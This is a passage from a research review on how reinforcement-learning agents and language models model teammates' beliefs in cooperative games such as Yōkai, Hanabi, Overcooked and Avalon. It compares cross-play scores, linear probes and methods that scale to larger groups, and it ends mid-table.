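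OBL's cross-play scores were below the 4 points that a cautious team gets by placing every hint correctly and winning. The proof that separate OBL runs reach the same policy assumes exact beliefs, but here a network had to predict the colours of all nine cards, with hints that might be false. The network's prediction error fell greatly after the first level and then levelled off. Self-play scores kept rising slowly with each level, but cross-play scores did not rise steadily. Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

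The researchers ran OBL only with two players because it needed a lot of computation and its results were weak. OBL has to simulate the game until the same player's next turn, and a Yōkai turn has four steps: two looks, a move and a hint. The simulation therefore takes eight steps with two players, compared with two in Hanabi, and would take 12 with three players and 16 with four. Even with two players, the agents used so much memory that the researchers cut the number of games running in parallel from 1,024 to 256.

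With three players, plain PPO still learned to play well with copies of itself, but its cross-play score was almost zero. Part of this drop may come from the entropy coefficient, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues set to 0.05 with two players and 0.01 with three. A lower coefficient makes play less random, and private conventions more likely. They tested Other-Play at 0.01 with both team sizes. It averaged 3.3 in self-play and 1.1 in cross-play with two players, and 3.0 and 1.2 with three, so the third player made little difference at this setting.

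The researchers could not raise the entropy coefficient as far with three players as with two. With two players, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted Other-Play's cross-play score from 1.1 to 4.8. With three, raising it to 0.03 cut the self-play score from 3.0 to 1.0. High-entropy PPO with three players learned to end the game on the first step, which wins only the few deals in which the cards already lie in groups. This fits the idea that teammates who act randomly spoil any plan that needs several of them to act correctly, though the longer game and the smaller share of cards that each player sees could also explain it.

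The four-player scores are weak evidence about coordination with strangers, because the agents couldn't even play with their own copies. They may have failed because it is hard to find any good strategy in a game with thousands of possible actions and a reward only at the end. Team size isn't the only obstacle, since plain PPO scored 0.0 in self-play with just two players on the full 16 cards. Without the memory aid, Other-Play also scored 0.0 on nine cards, and a network with a stronger memory raised this only to 0.3.

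### Policies that language models write as code

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues instead asked a language model to write a program that would play well with programs written independently. The model had a description of the game, tools for writing and running programs, and up to two hours. It could test a program by letting it play with a copy of itself, but had no access to the internet or the game's source code. Each run started afresh with differently worded instructions. The finished program played without help from the language model.

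The table shows average cross-play scores in two-player Yōkai, where each language model wrote six programs in separate runs.

| Source of the policy | Nine cards, with memory aid | Nine cards, without memory aid | Sixteen cards, with memory aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained network | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
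| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost as well when they played with programs from other runs. Weaker models did much worse, and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.0 with nine cards and the memory aid. GPT-6 Astra's cross-play average fell from 7.3 to 5.7 when it had to write its program in a single attempt, without testing it.

Programs written by different models also scored more with each other than the best trained networks did with agents from other runs of the same method, so the programs probably don't match only because one model has the same habits every time. Learning from similar text may still have helped the models. Chirra and colleagues tested what the models already knew about Hanabi and Overcooked V2, a version of Overcooked in which the cooks see different things, but not what they knew about Yōkai.

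One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for the 16-card game shows how such code models a partner. It keeps a probability for each colour of each card. If the partner has looked at two cards and moves one next to the other, the program treats the move as evidence that their colours match. If one card is known to be blue and every colour is equally likely for the other, the program multiplies the other card's weight for blue by exp(3 × 0.9), or about 15, which raises the probability of blue from 25% to about 83%. It then adjusts for how many cards of each colour remain.

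The program uses these guesses to decide which cards to look at and where to move them, but not to decide when to stop. It ends the game only when it can deduce every card's colour from what it has seen, the hints and the number of cards of each colour. It assumes that hints are true unless they contradict what it has seen. The rules don't require this, but a stranger is likely to share the convention. A partner's unusual habits might mislead the program for a few moves, but wouldn't on their own make it stop too soon.

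Other programs keep a belief about the partner's conventions. In some Overcooked V2 layouts, one cook sees the recipe and has to signal it to the other. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 weighs 17 hypotheses about what the partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates them as dishes are delivered. A program by GPT-6 Astra instead estimates how the partner interprets different arrangements of markers and chooses the arrangement most likely to get the right dish cooked. On the two layouts that require this kind of adaptation, the best programs averaged 172 and 218 in cross-play, compared with 7 and 23 for the best trained networks.

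Chirra and colleagues tested this method only on two-player Yōkai. It is still untested on the three- and four-player versions, where trained networks do worst. The program described above assumes a single partner, so to handle more players it would at least have to record which cards each teammate has looked at.

### Written programs in larger Hanabi teams

The same study did test Hanabi with three, four and five players. It compared PPO agents, programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote either from the rules alone or with a description of the H-group conventions, and the hybrid, the self-play learner that partly imitates such a program. Each agent played with others of its own kind from separate runs and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group conventions.

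| Agent | 3 players: cross-play | 3 players: with the bot | 4 players: cross-play | 4 players: with the bot | 5 players: cross-play | 5 players: with the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.59 | 7.18 | 24.43 | 8.85 | 23.60 | 11.94 |
| Program, rules only | 20.19 | 11.94 | 19.71 | 14.34 | 18.92 | 15.23 |
| Program, with conventions | 22.41 | 22.72 | 22.45 | 22.40 | 21.64 | 20.91 |
| Hybrid | 24.34 | 22.91 | 24.10 | 22.28 | 23.03 | 20.03 |

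The programs' cross-play scores barely fell below their self-play scores at any team size. With written conventions, they also played well with the bot in larger teams, although their scores dropped by one to two points with five players. The PPO agents had the highest cross-play scores and the lowest scores with the bot. Their scores with the bot rose as the team grew, but this may not mean they understood it better, because when two kinds of player fill three or more seats, at least two players share the same conventions.

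In three-player games, Chirra and colleagues also looked for the finesse, a move in which one player acts on a teammate's predictable mistake. They counted opportunities for one form of it, which uses a colour hint, and found them on fewer than one turn in 200. The PPO agents never started a finesse. GPT-6 Astra's programs started one on 0.35% of these opportunities without the conventions and 43% with them. The programs with the conventions completed the move on 32% of the opportunities, and the bot on 48%.

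The PPO agents still averaged 24.59, so a team can do almost perfectly without the finesse, the best-known example of higher-order reasoning in Hanabi. They might use other signals to similar effect, which this count would not include. The programs that do play the finesse may not reason about false beliefs either, since each player can follow a written convention.

### Linear probes

Scores can't show what a trained network has learned about the other players, so researchers also examine its internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on that state after the network has finished learning. If **h** is the list of numbers in the network's memory, the probe gives each possible answer *c* a score

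score(*c*) = **w**_c · **h** + b_c

and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights **w**_c and b_c on some games and test them on others, while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe is right more often than chance, the memory contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

For the Yōkai agents, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained one probe for each board position to predict the colour of the card there. They fitted the probes to 80% of each agent's self-play games, then tested them on the remaining games and on games with agents from other runs (cross-play). The probes beat chance for every method in self-play but were less accurate in cross-play, where scores were also lower.

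This is consistent with agents forming worse beliefs when they play with partners they didn't train with. However, the probes were fitted only to self-play games, and cross-play produces different boards. A probe can be less accurate on unfamiliar boards even if the network's information is just as good. Fitting new probes to cross-play games would distinguish between the two explanations.

The memory aid already displayed the colours of cards an agent had looked at, so the most useful result concerns the cards it hadn't. The probes predicted those unseen colours better than chance only for Other-Play and OBL agents. For the agents tested, more readable beliefs didn't go with better play. High-entropy PPO scored far higher than OBL in self-play, 7.5 against 4.8, but the probes couldn't find the unseen colours in its memory. Either it stored them in a more complicated form or it played without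 them.

A probe can also work out an answer that the network never computed. In Yōkai, for example, the agent's observation includes hints that narrow down the colour of unseen cards. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a single agent that pushes boxes around a grid, controls for this by training a second set of probes on the raw observation. If only the probes on the network's memory succeed, the network has probably computed the answer itself. Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared their probes with chance and with a player who remembers every card, which doesn't rule out that the probes worked out the answers themselves.

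Some networks hold only a little information about hidden cards, even after training designed to encourage it. *SkyNet* (2026) tried to predict the total value of the hidden cards in a competitive card game from the network's internal state. It measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. An ordinary network scored no better than 0. A version trained with extra predictions tied to the player's own point of view reached 0.08 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.17 for the opponents'.

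### Experiments on modelling a partner

Probes can also test for facts about another agent rather than about cards. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested agents with 46 unfamiliar partners, one at a time, in five layouts, and used probes to predict each partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent watched its partner. They worked best for agents that had trained with many partners and worst for agents that couldn't influence what their partner did, even compared with agents that had trained with only one partner. Agents apparently learn less about a partner when they have no use for a model of it.

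Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, borrowed a test from research on chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee will take food that a dominant one can't see and leave food that the dominant one can see. In their grid world, a learning agent played the low-ranking animal and a second agent, which didn't learn, played the dominant one. The learner gained 1,000 points for eating food the dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food it could.

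The best learner described the world relative to its own position and direction. It ate the food in 93% of the cases where it should have eaten it, and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it should have left it. In three of the four types of learner, linear probes could recover whether the dominant agent saw the food, and the probes' accuracy rose through the network's earlier layers. This suggests that the network calculated the answer, since a fact easily read from the input would have been just as clear in the first layer.

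Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because the agent needed thousands of games of the same task, whereas chimpanzees and children pass such tests without training. A network can also calculate what the other agent sees from that agent's position and direction and the position of the food, without representing what the agent knows or believes.

### What a probe leaves open

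A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information, because a network may store a card's colour and ignore it when choosing an action. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues did this by switching off an Overcooked agent's belief signal, and the agent's score fell.

A probe for card colours also doesn't show that an agent represents what its partner believes. The Yōkai probes tested first-order beliefs, which are about the cards themselves. A partner's belief differs from the facts only when the partner is wrong, so a probe can't distinguish the two when the partner is right. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses false beliefs to study models that process both video and text. It combines stories in which a character's belief is true with stories in which it is false,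 and the combinations formed separate clusters in some parts of the network. However, these models only watch the character and don't have to act with it.

An equivalent test in Yōkai could use a false hint. Suppose Ann knows that a card is red, and Bob, who has never seen it, relies on a hint that it is blue. Ann represents both the card's color and Bob's belief if her memory holds "red" for the first and "blue" for the second. With three players, the researchers could also let Carl see the card before the hint covers it. Ann would then need to represent different beliefs for Bob and Carl, and an agent that keeps one shared estimate of what the others think would fail. The Yōkai, partner-speed and food experiments can't distinguish separate beliefs from a shared estimate, because each probed agent had only one other agent to model.

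## Methods built for larger groups and how they were tested

An agent with four or nine teammates needs either many separate estimates or a simpler substitute. Methods for larger groups usually use a substitute, and each one leaves out something that a full set of beliefs would contain, such as how one teammate's choice depends on another's. Few experiments on these methods vary the number of agents while keeping the rest of the task the same, so it is often hard to tell whether a method copes with a larger group or the task became easier.

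### A separate estimate for each teammate

An agent can model every teammate separately and ignore the links between them. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *ToM2C*, did this with teams of cameras that turn to keep moving targets in view. A camera sees only the targets within a certain distance that no obstacle hides, but it knows where the other cameras are and which way they face. The team's reward is the share of targets that it covers. At regular intervals, each camera does the following:

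1. It estimates what each of the other cameras can see, given that camera's position and direction.
2. It estimates the probability that each of them will follow each target.
3. It decides whom to message. A message to Bob contains the sender's estimate of what Bob will do.
4. It chooses its own targets. For each target, it considers what it can see, the highest probability that any one teammate will follow the target, and the total of the messages it has received about it.

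Suppose Ann, Carl and Dana all expect Bob to follow target 3. Bob receives three messages with a high number for that target, which gives him a reason to follow it even if he was undecided. The messages help the team agree on who does what.

The cameras learn their estimates from a prediction loss, which compares each guess with what the teammate really chose:

loss = −Σ [*g* log *ĝ* + (1 − *g*) log(1 − *ĝ*)]

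Here *g* is 1 if the teammate chose the target and 0 if not, and *ĝ* is the predicted probability. The sum covers every pair of cameras and every target. A similar loss trains the predictions of what each teammate can see. Training alternates between improving these predictions and the policy, because otherwise each would keep changing in response to the other.

All the cameras are alike, so one network can model any teammate. The network stays the same size in a larger team, although each camera has to run it once per teammate. With ten cameras and ten targets, a camera estimates 90 probabilities, whereas a belief over every combination of its teammates' choices would need 2⁹⁰ entries, or about 10²⁷.

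Like the Bayesian Action Decoder's factorised belief about cards, the 90 probabilities leave out how the choices are related. If Ann's summary gives Bob and Carl each a 0.5 probability of following target 3, the chance that neither follows it can be anything from zero, if they always make opposite choices, to a half, if they always make the same one.

With four cameras and five targets, the team scored 75, against 80 for a search program that sees everything and controls all the cameras. A learning method in which every agent broadcasts to all the others scored 71. Three other methods, including a plain learner without messages, scored about 66. Removing the messages lowered the score, and removing the theory-of-mind network lowered it more. However, the cameras also use that network to decide whom to message, so removing it also meant changing the messaging.

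In a second task, seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks without colliding. The ToM2C team scored −0.79, where 0 would be perfect. A plain learner scored −2.47, and a method whose central coordinator assigns everyone a landmark scored −0.61. Unlike the plain learner, the ToM2C and coordinator teams used a separate policy for moving to a chosen landmark, so theory of mind may explain only part of ToM2C's lead over the plain learner.

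Wang, Zhong and colleagues also tested the team trained with four cameras and five targets, without further training, on every combination of two to ten cameras and two to ten targets. Its performance stayed close to the search program's throughout, while the method with a coordinator was less stable. This test does vary the number of cameras while holding the number of targets fixed, but it leaves out the version without the theory-of-mind network, so it can't show whether modelling teammates matters more in a larger team.

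### Tracking who knows what

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) presents SymmToM, a game in which agents need to know what their teammates know. Three or four agents share a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. On each turn an agent can move and say one piece aloud, but only agents in neighbouring cells hear it. An agent earns points for hearing a new piece and for telling others something new. Once it knows every piece, it can go to its own recharge base, where it earns a large reward and forgets everything it learned from others.

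Agents can see the whole grid, so they know who is standing next to whom, but they can't hear distant conversations. Each agent that tracks beliefs keeps a table with one row per piece of information and one column per agent, and updates it after every turn. It knows which other agents were close enough to hear whatever it said or heard, but has to guess what agents farther away said to each other. Sclar and colleagues tried three ways of guessing: assume that distant agents said nothing, assume that each said the piece its listeners were least likely to know, or train a small network to estimate the probabilities.

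The researchers compared these agents with a learner without memory, a recurrent network without the table, and an "oracle" that could see what everyone knew. They used two grid sizes, two team sizes and three amounts of information, and averaged nine training runs for each. The best belief-tracking version earned 42% more on average than the plain recurrent network. The oracle earned 127% more than the learner without memory. The network trained to guess distant conversations did no better than the simple assumptions, and sometimes did much worse.

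The 42% is probably an overestimate of what modelling other agents adds, because it comes from the best of three versions and because the table also records what the agent itself knows. The recurrent network went to its recharge base too early 41% more often than the oracle, while the two versions with simple assumptions did so about as often as the oracle. To avoid that mistake, an agent only needs to remember what it knows itself. The recurrent network also told its neighbours things they already knew 64% more often than the oracle. The same two versions again roughly matched the oracle, so their model of the others does seem to have helped.

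Adding a fourth agent lowered the learners' rewards by 11% on average. Agents that followed a simple rule, meeting in the centre and reciting everything they knew, earned 46% more with four, because each statement had one more possible listener. The learners therefore did not take advantage of the extra listener. But the number of pieces of information was always a multiple of the number of agents, so the larger teams also had more to learn and remember.

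The table covers only first-order beliefs. With four agents and twelve pieces it has 48 entries, and a table of second-order beliefs, meaning what each agent thinks the others know, would have 192. Sclar and colleagues left second-order beliefs to later work.

Keeping beliefs separate doesn't limit computation if the agent still plans over every combination of actions. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that keeps its own beliefs apart from those it attributes to others and searches through sequences of joint actions. It was tested with two agents that had to swap corners on a 3 × 3 grid. Two ordinary agents collided in the centre and got stuck, but an agent that predicted the other's route went around. Each agent had nine possible actions, so one step had 81 combinations. Five agents would have 59,049, before the program discards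 the unlikely ones. The paper describes the approach as potentially scalable but reports tests only on the small grid.

### Counting agents instead of telling them apart

In a large crowd, it may not matter who does what. A driver choosing a route needs to know how many others will take it, and their names make no difference. If *n* agents each choose one of *k* actions, there are *k*ⁿ joint actions, but the number of ways to divide the agents among the actions is only

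(*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! (*k* − 1)!)

With three actions this equals (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2.

| Agents, each with three actions | Joint actions | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 243 | 21 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,151 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | 501,501 |

An agent can compute the probability of each count by adding the other agents one at a time, without going through the joint actions. Suppose Bob will take the motorway with probability 0.5 and Carl with probability 0.8, independently of each other. The chance that neither takes it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the chance that both do is 0.4, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.5. If Dana takes it with probability 0.3, the chance that nobody does becomes 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the chance that exactly one does becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.38. For 100 agents with three actions, the calculation takes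 about 515,000 multiplications.

Sonu, Chen and Doshi used this property, called anonymity, in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015). They started from the interactive POMDP, in which an agent plans with nested models of the others, and made the results of an action depend only on how many agents of each kind take each action. They then solved a planning problem with more than 1,000 agents. Their experiments concern computing time, and show that planning is feasible in such a large population, but not how much an agent gains from modelling the others' beliefs.

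Mean-field methods simplify further by keeping only the average action. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent learns a value Q(*s*, *a*, *ā*), where *s* is the state, *a* is its own action and *ā* is the average of its neighbours' actions. With three possible actions, *ā* is a list of three proportions, however many neighbours there are. The method treats the effect of the group as an average of effects between pairs of agents, then replaces each neighbour's action with the average action. Individual deviations from the average add up to zero, so the effects of small deviations largely cancel.

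The paper tested groups of 100, 500 and 1,000 agents on a task in which the whole group must use about the right amount of a resource. Ordinary learners did well with 100 agents, but only the mean-field learners did well with 1,000, so their advantage grew with group size. These learners respond to the group's recent actions but don't estimate what any agent believes.

Counting how many players hold a belief fails when it matters which players hold it. In the Hanabi finesse, Bob has to know that Carl in particular will misread the hint, and that Carl plays after him. Bob can't decide whether to act if he knows only that one player has a false belief.

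### One representation for the whole group

Another option is to compress the group's beliefs into one joint representation. *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a single network for all agents. The network turns their observations into a hidden state, from which it predicts each agent's next observation, action and reward. Agents use the prediction as an extra input when choosing actions, and they also train in games that the network simulates.

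In the landmark task, this method reduced the group's penalty by 28% with two agents, 32% with three and 27% with four, compared with an earlier method that predicts the other agents' actions. The advantage stayed roughly constant as the team grew, although the number of landmarks grew too. The method also learned faster than four standard methods that don't model other agents, and Zhao and colleagues found similar advantages in small battles from the video game StarCraft II.

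These results are weak evidence for theory of mind. Every agent in the landmark task sees everything, so no agent has hidden knowledge for the others to infer. The simulated games also give the agents much more practice than the standard methods do, and the researchers didn't test the shared model without those games.

Tasha Kim's geometric belief spaces, described in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), compress the group's beliefs more strongly. Each agent holds a probability distribution over states of the world, and the program represents all these distributions together as one point in a three-dimensional space. At each update, an agent moves its belief towards those of its nearest neighbours (about seven in a group of 40) while staying close to its own observations. No agent represents what another believes about a third, so the method covers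 only first-order beliefs.

The geometric method took 1.19 milliseconds to run an update for 40 agents, 17 times less than a method with two levels of nested belief. From timings with 5 to 40 agents, Kim estimated that the geometric method's update time grows as *n*⁰·⁹⁵, where *n* is the number of agents. The nested method's time grew as *n*¹·⁸⁰, so going from 5 to 40 agents multiplies it by about 42, compared with about 7 for the geometric method. Kim expects the geometric method's time to grow faster in much larger groups, because the program still compares every pair of agents. A simple averaging baseline, in which each agent moves its belief a tenth of the way towards the group's average, was faster than either method.

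Kim tested these methods in a search for three hidden targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Each agent sees only three cells around it. The group succeeds if it finds at least two targets and its members' beliefs agree within 20 steps. The table shows the share of successful games.

| Method | 5 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents | 20 agents | 30 agents | 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of nested belief | 20% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
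| Trained network | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple averaging | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Geometric belief space | 30% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Unusually, this experiment changes only the number of agents. Each percentage comes from ten games, so differences of 20 points could easily be due to chance, and at no group size is any method clearly better than averaging. Adding agents made the task easier for every method because a larger group could search more of the grid. By 40 agents, a better model of beliefs could not have improved the results.

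The geometric method did better than simple averaging when information was less reliable. In one test, 15 agents had to agree on the best of five options while 40% of their observations were misleading. Agents using the geometric method agreed in every game, and 95% of them chose the right option. With simple averaging, agents agreed in 70% of games, and 76% chose correctly. But the geometric agents also had a filter that gave less weight to observations far from the group's average belief. When Kim removed it, their results fell to exactly those of simple averaging. The misleading observations were four times as strong as the true ones, which probably made them easier to spot. Simple averaging with a similar filter might therefore do nearly as well.

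### Listing every possibility when there are few

If only a few facts are hidden, an agent can keep an exact belief about the whole group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Too many cooks*, which tested agents in a version of Overcooked. Every cook sees the whole kitchen, so the only uncertainty is about what the others intend to do next. Using a method called Bayesian delegation, each agent assigns a probability to every possible way of giving each cook one task. With two cooks and two available tasks, there are four possibilities, including two in which both cooks work on the same task.

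After each step, a cook updates its belief using everyone's moves:

P(allocation | moves so far) ∝ P(allocation) × Π exp(β Q(*s*, *a*ᵢ))

The product runs over all the cooks and all the steps so far. Q(*s*, *a*ᵢ) measures how useful cook *i*'s move *a*ᵢ was in state *s* for the task that the allocation gives to that cook. The constant β sets how reliably the agent expects others to choose good moves. Suppose that at each step, Bob is three times as likely to move towards the tomato if he means to chop it as he is if he means to chop the lettuce. If the agent first considers the two tasks equally likely, one step towards the tomato raises the probability that Bob means to chop it to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

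Each cook then picks the most probable allocation and does its part. The update uses only what everyone saw, not what a cook knows about its own plans, so all the cooks arrive at nearly the same belief. Like players who share a public belief, they don't need beliefs about one another's beliefs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared these agents with a version that never updates its starting belief and with a greedy agent that ignores what the others are doing. The table shows the average number of steps to finish a dish, with a limit of 100.

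| Cooks | Bayesian delegation | Belief never updated | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3 | 37.6 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 75.9 |

Bayesian delegation, which updates beliefs from the others' moves, saved 2.3 steps with two cooks, a difference that could be chance, and 6.8 steps with three, about 2.4 times the standard error. This is one of the few direct signs that inferring intentions helps more in a larger group. However, adding the third cook hardly sped up the team that used Bayesian delegation and slowed down the team that never updated its beliefs, so inference seems to have mainly kept the extra cook from getting in the way.

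The number of allocations is the number of available tasks raised to the power of the number of cooks. If two tasks are available, such as chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, five cooks have 32 allocations. With four tasks they have 1,024. Cooks who share a task also have to plan their moves together, and five cooks with five moves each have 3,125 combinations per step. The experiments use at most three cooks, so they don't reach the sizes at which this growth becomes a serious problem.

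*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that tracks exact beliefs in a harder social problem, the game Avalon. Two of the five players are spies who know each other. Of the other three, one is Merlin, who knows who the spies are but must avoid making that obvious. In each round, the players vote on a team to send on a mission, and any spy on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The spies win if three missions fail, or if three succeed and the spy who is the assassin then correctly names Merlin.

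Merlin can be any of the five players, the assassin any of the other four, and the other spy any of the remaining three, which makes 60 possible role assignments. DeepRole keeps a probability for each one and removes those that the mission results contradict. If Ann and Bob go on a mission and one of them makes it fail, at least one of them is a spy, so DeepRole removes the 18 assignments in which neither is, leaving 42. If both make it fail, six remain.

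A player's private information is also limited. An ordinary player knows only their own role, Merlin might see any of six pairs of spies, and each of the two spies might have any of four partners. That makes 15 possible situations per player, and a strategy needs one decision rule for each. DeepRole repeatedly simulates the next part of the game for all these situations and shifts its choices towards actions that would have done better. A neural network estimates each player's chances from the 60 probabilities, so the program doesn't have to simulate every game to the end.

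DeepRole beat other learned and handwritten programs in five-player games. In online games with people, it also did better than human players, both as a partner and as an opponent. These results show that an exact belief can support strong play in a group of five, even when players lie about who they are. They don't show how much the belief contributed, because the rival programs differ from DeepRole in other ways. All the games had five players. Counted the same way, Avalon has 420 role assignments with seven players and three spies, and 5,040 with ten players and four spies. Both lists are still short enough to keep in full, unlike a list of the possible deals in five-player Hanabi.

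### Language models that write their beliefs down

Language models can keep beliefs as ordinary text. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) had a team of three language models search five rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the team had to use coloured wire cutters in the right order, and each agent had only two of the three colours. Each agent could see what was in its own room and where its teammates were, and could send everyone a message each round. The models could remember only the last two rounds, so the researchers asked some of them to keep a written record of what they believed about the rooms and bombs, and to update it every round.

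After many of the agents' actions, the researchers also asked one agent what it knew, what a teammate knew, or what a teammate thought the agent knew. People who could see the whole game judged the answers.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to defuse all the bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Actions that the rules allow | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct about its own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
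| Correct about a teammate's knowledge | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct about a teammate's view of its own knowledge | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Agents trained by reinforcement learning for 45 million steps needed 11.0 rounds, so agents with the written record did almost as well. The record describes only the agent's own view of the world, not what teammates believe. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from better memory, and models that can read much longer texts may no longer need that help. Better memory also seems to have improved the answers about teammates, since an agent that remembers who visited which room can work out what they saw. The improvement was smallest for second-order beliefs. Li and colleagues suggest adding each teammate's knowledge to the record, but didn't try it. They ran three trials per condition, always with three agents.

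The later paper *ToM2Vec* trains a language model to predict a partner's reasoning as ten lists of numbers instead of text, because a written summary tends to commit the model to a single guess. Besides the two-player games, the method was tested on a negotiation among six parties with private preferences, in which a deal counts if at least five accept it. The untrained model reached a deal in 62 of 100 negotiations and the trained one in 71. A model trained to write out the partner's reasoning reached 64 deals. Just prompting the model to think about the others led to 68, so much of the improvement may not require the new representation.

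The paper also tested what the models had inferred about their partners in two-player Overcooked. The trained model correctly chose what its partner thought it was doing 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the untrained model and 17% for random guessing. That question involves only two agents, whereas each member of a group of six has five others to consider and 20 opinions that those others hold about one another. The negotiation experiment didn't measure any of these or vary the number of parties. In larger teams, messages can also spread one agent's mistaken belief to all the others.

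### How people predict a group of five

People seem to use a shortcut similar to counting. Khalvati, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Other Minds*, studied a game in which five players each decide in every round whether to give up one unit of money. If enough of them do, every player receives two units, including those who gave nothing. Some games required two volunteers and others required four. Players learned how many had volunteered, but not who.

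In the researchers' model, a player tracks one quantity, the probability that a typical member of the group will volunteer, and updates its belief about it after each round. Suppose a player starts as if it had seen two people volunteer and two refuse, which gives an estimate of 50%. If three of the four others volunteer in the next round, the tally becomes five out of eight, or 62.5%. The calculation would be no harder with 50 players.

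The model also plans ahead, and the game's payoffs explain why it has to. A player's own contribution changes the result only if exactly one too few of the others volunteer, so its expected gain in the current round is

2 × P(the others are exactly one short) − 1

If each of the four others volunteers independently with the same probability, the chance that they are exactly one volunteer short is at most about 42%. Volunteering therefore always loses money on average in the current round, and it can benefit the volunteer only by encouraging others to volunteer later.

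This model predicted people's choices better than the existing models Khalvati and colleagues tested. They concluded that people in large anonymous groups model the group's "mind" and consider how their own actions will influence it. The experiment can't show whether people would track individuals if they could, because the players never learned who had volunteered.

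## Experiments on what wrong beliefs cost a team

A wrong belief about a teammate can do more harm than no belief at all, because a player who acts on it may make a serious mistake. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how accurate beliefs have to be before a team should act on them. They took a coordinator that acts on its beliefs about teammates, made a chosen share of those beliefs wrong, and compared the results with those of a team that ignored such beliefs. They also tested what happens when several agents observing the same teammate all make the same mistake.

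### The break-even accuracy

Suppose that acting on a correct belief gains a team 1 point, acting on a wrong one costs it *L* points, and ignoring the belief changes nothing. If the belief is correct with probability *a*, acting on it gains on average

*a* − (1 − *a*) × *L*

This is positive only if *a* is greater than the break-even accuracy, *L*/(1 + *L*). If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the belief has to be right more than half the time. If a mistake loses three times as much, the belief has to be right more than 75% of the time. The same belief module can therefore help in one task and do harm in another, even if it is equally accurate in both.

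Most teams act on many beliefs at once, so Beaumaster and Schrater measured the break-even point by experiment. They scaled each team's result so that 0 is the score of a team that ignores its beliefs and 1 is the score of a team whose beliefs are all correct.

One of their tasks was four-player Hanabi with an added rule that each player secretly follows one of two conventions. Under convention A, a player plays the newest of the cards identified by a colour hint and keeps the cards identified by a rank hint. Convention B swaps these responses. Each player has a belief about the convention of each of the three others, so the team has 12 beliefs. Suppose Ann wants Bob to keep his 5s and thinks he follows A, so she names the rank. If Bob follows B, he plays the newest of those 5s and the team probably loses a life. A team that ignored conventions and gave only hints that are safe under both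 scored between 11.1 and 13.2 points in the various settings, while a team with correct beliefs scored between 18.3 and 20.0.

The break-even accuracy was 0.62 when the team had five lives and 0.85 when it had one. Under the formula for a single belief, these values would mean that a mistake loses about 1.6 times as much as a success gains with five lives, and about 5.5 times as much with one.

The break-even accuracy also rose with the penalty for mistakes in two other tasks. In one, a coordinator assigned jobs to twelve workers, each of whom followed one of ten hidden rules. The break-even accuracy rose from 0.66 when a bad assignment wasted a round to 0.78 when it also removed the worker for several rounds. The other was Level-Based Foraging, where six agents collect food that often takes several of them to lift. There, the break-even accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.64 as the penalty for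 a failed attempt increased.

The foraging team is penalized when the coordinator overestimates the agents' strength and sends too few of them. If it underestimates their strength, it sends more agents than necessary and the attempt still succeeds, so the break-even accuracy for underestimates stayed at 0.70 however large the penalty was. When the workers did nothing unless the coordinator gave them a task, the team had no reward to lose, and acting on beliefs was no worse than ignoring them at any accuracy.

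### When several players make the same mistake

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a belief about Carl, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and at least one is wrong 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. If they always hold the same belief, both are wrong 20% of the time, and there are no cases where only one is wrong.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
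|---|---|---|
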